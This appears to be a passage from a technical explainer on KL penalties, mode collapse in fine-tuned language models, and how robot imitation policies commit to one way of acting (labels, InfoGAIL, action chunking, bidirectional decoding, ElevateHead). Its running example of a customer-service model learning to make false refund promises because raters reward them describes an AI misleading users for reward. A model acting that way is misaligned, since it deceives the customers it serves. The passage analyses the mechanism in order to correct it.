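This repair loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states, whereas the pessimistic imitator tightens it there. The better choice depends on the reward. A robot whose reward correctly registers an open door needs freedom to learn in states the recordings don't cover, but a model rewarded for pleasing customers could use that freedom to mislead them.

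### Why fine-tuned models settle on one kind of answer

Much of the later work on KL penalties has studied loss of variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how models trained on problems with checkable answers often become more likely to solve a problem on one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. A model that solves every problem 30 percent of the time will solve about 97 percent of them within ten independent attempts. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest does better on a single attempt, but still solves only 50 percent of them within ten.

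*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability under the base model keeps some. But that probability may be negligible. For any two answers, the solution given above implies

$$\ln\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to argue that training often collapses because the target itself has only one mode. If two answers are equally likely under the base model but their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, the target makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

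If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the base model, however weak the penalty. For example, if the base model uses one correct method a ninth as often as another, and both earn the same reward, the fine-tuned model will also use it a ninth as often.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model was more likely to write. The formula explains why 1 was more common but not why the model stopped writing the other number, since the ideal solution keeps the base model's ratio. The penalty may have been too weak to prevent this. If the base model wrote 1 with probability 0.7, always writing 1 would give a KL divergence of only $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$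 nats. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty would be 0.0036 points of reward, which chance variation in training could easily outweigh.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation. When right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, weakening the penalty moves the target toward the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, which preserves variety. But a real network may be unable to represent that filtered model. Suppose it can either give varied answers that are right 95 percent of the time, with a divergence of 1 nat from the base model, or always give the same right answer, with a divergence of 8 nats. Repetition raises the reward by 0.05 and the penalty by $7\beta$, so it scores higher overall whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.007. The paper presents this mechanism as a qualitative prediction.

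The reward may favor typical answers as well. *Verbalized Sampling* examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters found the response that a base model considered more likely to be more helpful overall. If the reward includes $\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$ for this preference, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},$$

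which has the same effect among equally good answers as lowering the temperature. With $\alpha/\beta=5$, a 60–40 split between two jokes becomes 92–8.

Researchers disagree about how much to blame reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) identifies it as the main cause. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model reaches the same target with either direction of KL, so the shape of the target matters more. They also show that switching to a forward KL penalty changes the target, and the new target may also have only one mode. As with distillation, either view can be right, depending on whether the network can match its target.

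### What the remedies change

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward. Among the answers that score above a threshold, it picks the one that the base model finds most likely, $z$, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The base model's preferences then cancel out of the formula for the best policy, so all good answers become equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs split almost evenly between the two and still used the right format. On creative questions, models trained with the remedy gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, or 4.62 with a forward KL penalty, compared with 3.88 for an otherwise similar method. A measure of variety in meaning hardly changed and stayed below the base model's level.

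The bonus exactly cancels the penalty for choosing a rare answer. This is useful when the reward is reliable, as with a checked proof. But if customers rated the false refund above the threshold, it would become as likely as the most common good reply, even if the base model wrote it only once in a million chats.

Other remedies make different choices about which variety to keep:

- *Whatever Remains Must Be True* aims directly at the filtered base model, so correct answers keep their original proportions. A family of divergences lets the designer trade precision against variety.
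- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the fact that the usual objective weights each outcome by its current probability, which amplifies outcomes that are already common. Removing this factor makes final probabilities proportional to reward. Outcomes worth 1.0 and 0.9 would then occur 53 and 47 percent of the time, but one worth 0.1 would still occur a tenth as often as the best.
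- Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues calculate rewards for a whole group of answers at once, taking into account how often each answer appears, to encourage equal use of all the valid ones.
- *Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to behave differently for each of several numbered tokens, and rewards differences only between answers that are good enough.

*Verbalized Sampling* needs no training and prompts the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one. In creative writing, this increased diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, so at least some collapsed models can still produce the other answers.

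If a user wants one correct proof, it doesn't matter if the model always gives the same one. But collapse does harm when people need different ideas, several distinct attempts at a hard problem, or a simulated population whose members disagree.

### Which part is at fault?

The log-ratio formula has one term for the base model and another for the reward divided by the penalty strength, so we can change each part separately. For the false refund promise, the results are:

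| Change | Share of false promises |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The base model makes the promise once in a million chats | 0.015% |
| The reward no longer favors the promise | 1% |
| The penalty strength is 5 instead of 1 | 2.7% |

The reward determines which outputs training favors, the base model determines how likely those outputs are at the start, and the penalty limits how far training can shift the model toward them. The silent teachers arose because the reward favored empty replies and the base model readily continued them. The raters' preference for typical text is a fault in the reward. The robot clone's overconfidence is a fault in the base model. So is the low probability of a correct method that people seldom wrote down, which the penalty then preserves. Collapse over tiny differences in reward happens when the penalty is too weak for the scale of the rewards. Even if the reward,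 base model and penalty are all sound, networks that can't represent the target and chance variation in training can reduce variety.

Strengthening the penalty is the easiest of these changes, but it limits improvements just as much. If customers also gave 5 extra points for a clear explanation that the base model wrote 1 percent of the time, a penalty strength of 5 would limit that explanation to 2.7 percent too.

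## How can an imitator be made to choose one way and keep to it?

Fine-tuning can make a model settle on one answer, but which answer depends on the reward and partly on chance. For engineers who want more control over the choice, the simplest remedy is to train only on demonstrations of one way, such as the drives that pass the obstacle on the left. This removes the disagreement between demonstrations, along with alternatives the model may need. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in several positions. If the data includes only one of these positions, the robot has no alternative when an obstacle or a joint limit rules it out.

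### Telling the demonstrators apart

Labels let engineers keep all the recordings. During training, the imitator receives a label with each demonstration, such as the guard's name. When it acts, someone sets the label at the start and keeps it fixed for the whole episode. The label has to describe what varies between demonstrations. A name works for guards who each have a favorite loop, but it wouldn't help with a driver who goes left on some days and right on others, so that driver's demonstrations must be labeled left or right.

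In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used such a label for Kitchen, where a robot completes four subtasks in any order. Their scripted demonstrator drew an order before each episode, and the imitator received that order as an input. The imitator then did best when it looked at the scene again after every action. With the human recordings, which had no such label, it did better carrying out several actions between looks.

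Most recordings have no labels, so an algorithm has to work out the groups. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, group trajectories by the goal that seems to lie behind them. Their method starts with a random reward function for each group and alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that trajectory $i$ belongs to group $j$:

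$$z_{ij}\propto\rho_j\prod_{t}\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the group's current share of the data and $\pi_j$ is a policy that favors actions with high expected reward under the group's reward function. It then refits each reward function, giving every trajectory a weight of $z_{ij}$, and updates the shares.

In a simulated highway, one person played four kinds of driver, from one who avoided every collision and stayed on the road to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The method was then given a short sample of one driver's behavior and had to drive for that driver. Grouping the earlier recordings first worked much better than pooling them as if they came from one driver.

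When the sample doesn't make clear which group a driver belongs to, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the groups' reward functions, weighted by each group's probability, and plan with that average. This can produce a compromise that neither driver would choose. For example, if a hurried driver counts a near miss as 1 lost minute, a cautious driver counts it as 4, and the two are equally likely, the averaged reward function counts it as 2.5.

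| Way of driving | Minutes saved | Near misses | Value to the hurried driver | Value to the cautious driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Reckless | 10 | 5 | 5 | −10 | −2.5 |

The hurried driver would drive recklessly and the cautious one carefully, but the averaged reward favors moderate driving. This compromise is sensible for someone who doesn't know which driver is in the car, and it disappears as evidence about the driver accumulates.

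Grouping by goal also can't separate people who want the same thing, such as drivers who pass an obstacle on different sides but all want to arrive quickly and safely. An imitator that plans a best route for that goal will still take one side, but one that draws each action at random, with better actions more likely, can switch sides.

### Codes that the imitator assigns itself

InfoGAIL needs no labels, because it gives the imitator a random code $c$ for each episode. To reward use of the code, Li and colleagues train a second network $Q$ to guess it from the imitator's behavior. The imitator earns a larger bonus when the guess is good:

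$$L_I=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c)\ \le\ I(c;\tau).$$

$H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, and $I(c;\tau)$ is the mutual information, or how much an observer can learn about the code from the behavior. In the two-guard example with two equally likely code values, if the imitator ignores the code, $Q$ can do no better than chance, and the bonus is $-\ln2+\ln2=0$. If each value always leads to its own loop, $Q$ is always right and the bonus is $\ln2$.

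But the bonus doesn't ensure that each code reproduces a demonstrator. On the road with two obstacles, where half the drivers always go left and half always go right, one code could mean "left, then right" and the other "right, then left", although no demonstrator drove either way. Cars would still pass each obstacle on the left half the time, so the classifier that compares single steps would find no difference. The bonus would also be at its maximum, because $Q$ could infer the code from either turn. A classifier that receives whole episodes would rule this out.

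Using one code for a whole episode also assumes that the demonstrator's way of acting doesn't change during the episode. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) describes InfoGAIL's codes as capturing differences between demonstrators. It develops another objective for demonstrations that contain several subtasks with unmarked boundaries, where the code has to change at the right moments.

Training can also remove information about the mode from a robot policy's latent code, as Datres and colleagues found on their navigation tasks.

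### When the number of groups is wrong

If there are too few groups, demonstrators who behave differently end up in the same one, and the imitator still averages or wavers within that group. Having too many groups usually does less harm. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave their method 12 paths through a small grid with puddles, from one person who avoided the puddles and one who ignored them, and set it to find five groups. It returned the two correct policies and three copies. Copies can be harmless, but they leave less data for each group. A user who picks a group at random will also pick a duplicated demonstrator too often, unless each group's probability matches its share of the data.

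A good fit to the recordings doesn't show that the groups are right. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) tested the same two-step method on grids where each traveler had one of three preferences. From random starting points, the method's average error in grouping the trajectories was 0.13, where 0 is perfect. The error fell to 0.03 when the method started from trajectories already grouped by their total features. Yet the two versions predicted new trajectories about equally well.

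In the same tests, the grouping was most accurate with three groups, the true number, and adding more groups did not improve the learned rewards further. Engineers can estimate the number with statistical criteria that penalize extra groups, or by testing on held-out data. For taxi trips in Porto, an automatic estimate gave about three groups, but nobody knows the true number. Between 85 and 90 percent of the drivers fell into one group, which preferred roads with higher speed limits.

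### Carrying out several actions before looking again

Action chunking can make an imitator keep to one choice without using groups. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them without using new observations before the policy predicts another sequence. Suppose a car's position doesn't show which side it has chosen during the first 16 steps toward an obstacle. A policy that picks left or right with equal probability at every step keeps to the same side for all 16 steps in only one of every $2^{15}$ approaches on average, or about one in 33,000. If it carries out 8 actions at a time, it picks only twice and keeps to the same side in half of its approaches, and if it carries out 16 at a time, it picks once and never switches during those steps.

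The same mechanism helps with pauses. A person who stops for a second before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted. The last two camera frames don't show this, so a policy that receives only those frames may pause again each time and never move on. Zeng and colleagues saw this in robots that kept aligning a table leg or a gear without inserting it. They also saw switching, as when a robot in Kitchen approached the light switch, turned abruptly toward a knob and collided.

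To test the cause, the researchers compared human demonstrators with scripted ones whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe. On all four simulated tasks, policies trained on human recordings did best with action chunks of intermediate length, while those trained on scripted recordings did best when they took a new observation after every action. On the table-leg task, the researchers then gave the scripted demonstrator hidden plans, delays and repeated alignments, and longer chunks became useful again.

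In each of three rounds, the researchers added 40 corrective demonstrations, which started shortly before a failure and showed how to continue. The robots made fewer basic mistakes, such as missed insertions, but those that had learned from the demonstrator with hidden plans still got stuck repeating alignments. The corrections came from the same demonstrator, so they contained the same ambiguity.

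No chunk length is best for every environment. A robot can't react to what happens during a chunk until the chunk ends, which takes 0.8 seconds for a chunk of 8 at 10 actions per second. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) isolated the trade-off in a simulation with 11 positions in a row. The demonstrator moved forward one position at a time but paused for several steps in the middle. When every move worked, chunks of 10 reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20 percent of moves failed at random, chunks of 5 were best, and when 40 percent failed, looking after every action was best.

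### How much of chunking's success is commitment?

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) doubt that keeping to a plan is the main benefit of action chunking. They tested policies that choose a single action at each step from an observation several steps old. Such a policy samples a new action at every step, so it loses the consistency within a chunk. It still did as well as chunking or better on a suite of 90 manipulation tasks.

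They attribute the gains to other effects. People react with a delay, and on these tasks an observation from 10 steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. Acting on old observations also reduces the build-up of errors. A chunked policy also learns to predict an action from observations of different ages, which makes it behave like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel.

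Their policies rarely had two distinct options to choose between, so this is weak evidence about tasks where they do. Both groups agree that people's actions depend on more than the current scene, but they disagree about how much of chunking's benefit comes from reducing the build-up of errors. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. The 90 tasks had 50 demonstrations each, whereas Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more. When Zeng and colleagues used only 100, chunks of 4 were best even for the scripted demonstrator.

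### A longer memory instead of a longer chunk

If chunks help because the policy lacks information about what it was doing, a longer memory should make them unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks for a pair of robot arms: shaking exactly one pill out of a bottle, and sliding a paper slip into a bag barely wider than the slip. The table shows success rates over 20 trials each.

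| Frames in memory | Pill: 2 / 4 / 8 actions per look | Slip: 2 / 4 / 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% / 60% / 75% | 60% / 40% / 80% |
| 8 | 90% / 80% / 60% | 85% / 70% / 55% |
| 12 | 75% / 70% / 60% | 75% / 65% / 65% |

The longest chunks worked best with 2 frames, and the shortest worked best with 8. The best result with 8 frames was better than the best with 2 by only 3 trials in one task and 1 trial in the other, which could be chance. But the best chunk length reversed in both tasks, and four simulated tasks showed the same pattern.

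A policy with a longer memory needs more data, because it has more inputs and so encounters more combinations it hasn't seen. On the table-leg task with a scripted demonstrator, policies with a long memory still did poorly at the shortest chunk lengths after 200 demonstrations. After 1,000, they reached 93.2 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for the best policy with 2 frames. As with the guards, memory helps only after the first choice.

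### Switching at the boundaries between chunks

Two action chunks drawn independently can belong to different ways of doing the task, so a robot may start to pass an obstacle on the left in one chunk and on the right in the next. A common fix is to average the overlapping parts of successive chunks. This smooths the motion, but averaging a left path with a right one sends the robot into the obstacle.

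Liu and colleagues' bidirectional decoding selects a chunk instead of blending several. At each step, the policy draws a batch of candidates, 16 by default, and chooses the one with the lowest total of two scores. The first measures how far a candidate departs from the chunk chosen a step earlier:

$$\mathcal{L}_B=\sum_{\tau}\rho^{\tau}\,\big\|a^{\text{new}}_{t+\tau}-a^{\text{old}}_{t+\tau}\big\|,$$

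where $\rho$ can give less weight to actions further ahead. The second is the candidate's average distance from samples of the fully trained policy, minus its average distance from samples of an earlier, poorly trained version. It favors typical plans of the better policy, so that the robot doesn't cling to an old plan only because it is old.

The method depends on finding a candidate that continues the old plan. Suppose the old plan goes left. If each candidate goes left with probability one half, a batch of 16 almost certainly contains one that does. If the probability is only 10 percent, about 19 percent of batches contain none ($0.9^{16}\approx0.19$), and the robot has to switch.

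The method raised success by 32 percent relative to taking a single sample, on seven simulated tasks with diffusion policies that took a new observation after every action. In a separate test on Push-T, Liu and colleagues used a different policy and disturbed the robot's movements. The figures are success rates in percent.

| | No disturbance | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chunks, one sample | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
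| Long chunks, bidirectional decoding | 66.1 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| Look after every action, one sample | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Look after every action, bidirectional decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Without disturbance, looking after every action lowered performance by 15 points, and bidirectional decoding recovered about a third of that loss. With strong disturbance, most of the improvement came simply from looking more often. The method raised computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds per decision. In 20 trials per method, a real robot trying to grasp a cup that someone was pulling along on a string succeeded about twice as often with bidirectional decoding as with the alternatives.

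Zeng and colleagues object that any method that ties new actions to old ones makes the imitator somewhat less able to react. Engineers then have to tune the strength of the tie instead of the length of the chunk.

### ElevateHead: choose once and hold the choice

A robot can keep to the left of an obstacle and still adjust its steering. Chunking fixes the actions themselves for a while, whereas *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) fixes only the choice of way and lets the policy keep responding to the scene.

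Yang first asked when the choice matters. In a simulated task, a point had to get past an obstacle, and 400 demonstrations showed one, two or four ways around it. Yang compared a regression policy that penalizes absolute errors with five policies that sample their actions.

| Demonstrations | Average success of the sampling policies minus regression |
|---|---|
| One way | −0.03 |
| Two ways | +0.72 |
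| Two ways, and the path between them also works | −0.04 |
| Two ways, small difference in starting position hints at the way | +0.13 |
| Two ways, larger difference in starting position | −0.06 |

As in the bowel-grasping test, sampling helps when the choice is fully open and an action between the options is invalid. The direction of the advantage is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.93 over five training runs.

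ElevateHead then works as follows:

1. It sorts the recorded hand paths into at most 32 modes, without labels.
2. It marks a recorded state as a decision point if the next ten actions in similar states form at least two groups, using Datres and colleagues' way of counting modes.
3. A small network learns to recognize decision points and to predict the probability of each mode there.
4. At the first decision point of an episode, a gate checks whether the choice is really open. If it is, the policy draws one mode and receives it as an input until the episode ends. Otherwise it acts without a mode.

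The gate uses the entropy $H$ of the predicted probabilities. With $M$ modes, the final version commits if

$$\frac{H}{\ln M}\ \ge\ \min\Big(0.5,\ \frac{\ln 2}{\ln M}\Big).$$

Earlier versions required 0.5, which proved too strict when starting positions varied more. The sorting step then split the same two routes into about 30 modes, so the old rule required the probability to be spread as widely as over $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$ equally likely modes. The new rule requires only two. At the largest variation, the new rule raised the share of episodes with a commitment from 22 to 81 percent and success from 74 to 91 percent. When the policy took a new observation after every step, changes of route fell from 1.38 to 0.35 per episode.

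### What happened on new tasks

Yang tested each version on tasks not used to design it and compared it with the Behavior Transformer (BeT), the strongest existing policy overall in these tests.

| Version | New task | Success minus BeT's, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting-2 | −15.7 |
| 2 | Sorting-4 | −11.1 |
| 2 | Pushing | −64.8 |
| 3 | Aligning | −22.9 |
| 4 | Stacking | +1.6, within uncertainty |
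| 4 | Kitchen | −6.3 |
| 5 | Kitchen | +16.0 |

Not all of the early failures concerned commitment. On the pushing task, for example, the fault lay in how training penalized errors.

In Kitchen, version 5 completed all four subtasks in 45.2 percent of episodes and BeT in 29.3 percent, over ten training runs with 500 episodes each. Versions 4 and 5 use the same trained networks, so version 5's gain over version 4 comes from two changes in how the policy uses those networks. Yang attributes the gain to one of these changes. Version 4 chose a new mode whenever the arm seemed to have stalled, and because kitchen work moves the arm little in the plane that this rule monitored, it did so about four times per episode. The same networks completed all four subtasks in 24.8 percent of episodes when the gate was held closed so that they never received a mode. These results are good evidence that keeping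 to one choice helps on this task.

Yang claims an advantage only over BeT trained under the same conditions, because BeT's published success rate is 44 percent, almost the same as ElevateHead's. The released version of BeT peaked at 34 percent when Yang examined it. The claim does not extend to diffusion policies because, although Yang's own never completed the task, a released one with a different network and different action commands completed it in all 50 test episodes.

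If an imitator keeps to one mode, the user can also choose which one. When Yang set the mode by hand, the first completed subtask was the intended one in 95 percent of successful episodes. But success rates ranged from 7 to 84 percent depending on the mode.

Version 5's results varied across the tasks used to develop it. Both it and BeT always succeeded on the basic obstacle task. On avoiding, which has several routes past obstacles, version 5 succeeded 96.7 percent of the time and BeT 81.3 percent, and tests with the gate closed showed that commitment was responsible for the difference. Version 5 did slightly better on aligning, but it committed in only 3 percent of those episodes, so commitment can't explain that gain. On pushing, the difference was too small to interpret.

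Commitment was weak on the aligning task because the objects started in a different place in every demonstration. The network assigned almost all the probability to one way in each layout, although the layout barely predicted which way the demonstrators went. Guessing from similar layouts was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the more common way. The network had probably memorized which choice went with which layout. An experimental variant instead learned its probabilities from the ten most similar demonstrations. Commitment rose to 59 percent on aligning and from 32 to 64 percent on stacking, with no detectable change in success. With only 100 demonstrations of the obstacle task, the original committed in 2 percent of episodes and the variant in 57 percent.

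Yang also tried to use the measured number of modes to predict which other tasks would favor sampling. The predictions failed on all six datasets from one robot benchmark and on the avoiding and sorting tasks, so an engineer can't yet use the measurement to decide whether a task needs this remedy. All of the evidence comes from simulations.

### Looking sooner or committing for longer

In Yang's avoiding task, averaging policies did not need to commit to one way of acting. Two of them, including Pan and colleagues' two-step policy, never succeeded when they took a new observation every 10 steps but always succeeded when they took one every 2 steps.

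A likely explanation is that small deviations break the tie. Suppose a car drifts slightly left, to where 60 percent of the recorded drivers were going left. The average action there is a slight left turn, which takes the car to where 90 percent were going left and the average is a firm left turn. If the policy gets new observations often enough, it steers the car to one side before the car reaches the obstacle, but if it first carries out 10 nearly straight actions, the car may reach the obstacle before it has turned far enough.

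A sampling policy in the same place turns right 40 percent of the time, so looking more often gives it more chances to switch direction. Looking more often can therefore harm a policy that samples, though it can help one that averages if the car drifts and has room to turn. Evidence beyond this task is limited. In a sorting task with camera images, looking every 2 steps raised one regression policy's success by 24 points, but a planned test of whether frequent looking closes the gap between sampling and regression was inconclusive.

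### When keeping to a choice does harm

Yang blocked the route the policy had chosen with a wall that appeared in no demonstration. The sampling policies, including ElevateHead, succeeded in only 33 to 48 percent of episodes, and regression never succeeded. Keeping to one choice doesn't help a robot recover when that choice is bad. A person who sees the wall can set the mode to the other side, but a robot acting alone needs something to trigger the switch.

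That reason is hard to define. Version 4 used a rule for stalled arms, but in Kitchen normal work triggered it. Having the policy reconsider only after it completed a subtask was safer. This version completed 42.7 percent of Kitchen episodes, close to the 45.2 percent for keeping one choice throughout, but it relied on the simulator to report when a subtask was complete.

Commitment is also wrong when the choice should depend on something the robot learns later. A car that decides to go before it can see the traffic light shouldn't keep going if the light turns out to be red. Keeping to a choice makes sense when the options are equally good and remain so.

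The table matches each cause to the remedies that address it, including several from earlier sections.

| Cause | What addresses it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average features can't distinguish the demonstrators' behavior from a mixture of other policies | Adding the missing feature; having a person pick one acceptable policy | More recordings |
| Training compares only single steps | Comparing whole episodes; labels for the demonstrator or the way | A larger classifier; a self-assigned code alone |
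| The policy can express only one action or one bell curve, and averages | Sampling policies; labels; looking more often, if small deviations soon settle the side | Longer chunks; more recordings |
| The policy forgets which way it chose | A longer memory; longer chunks; a mode held for the episode | Sampling alone; corrections from a demonstrator with the same hidden plans |
| Successive chunks follow different ways | Bidirectional decoding; a held mode | Averaging the chunks |
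| Diffusion training loses one of the ways | Pairing noise with similar actions during training | Holding a choice |
| The imitator can't do what the demonstrators did | Rewarding useful results | Labels, chunks or memory |
| The demonstrators saw something hidden from the imitator | Providing the information; learning to look for it; asking for help | Always taking the likeliest action; holding a choice |
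| Fine-tuning amplifies a rare error | Correcting the reward or the base model | Always taking the likeliest output |
| The chosen way becomes blocked | Choosing again after a reliable sign of trouble | Longer chunks; holding the choice more firmly |
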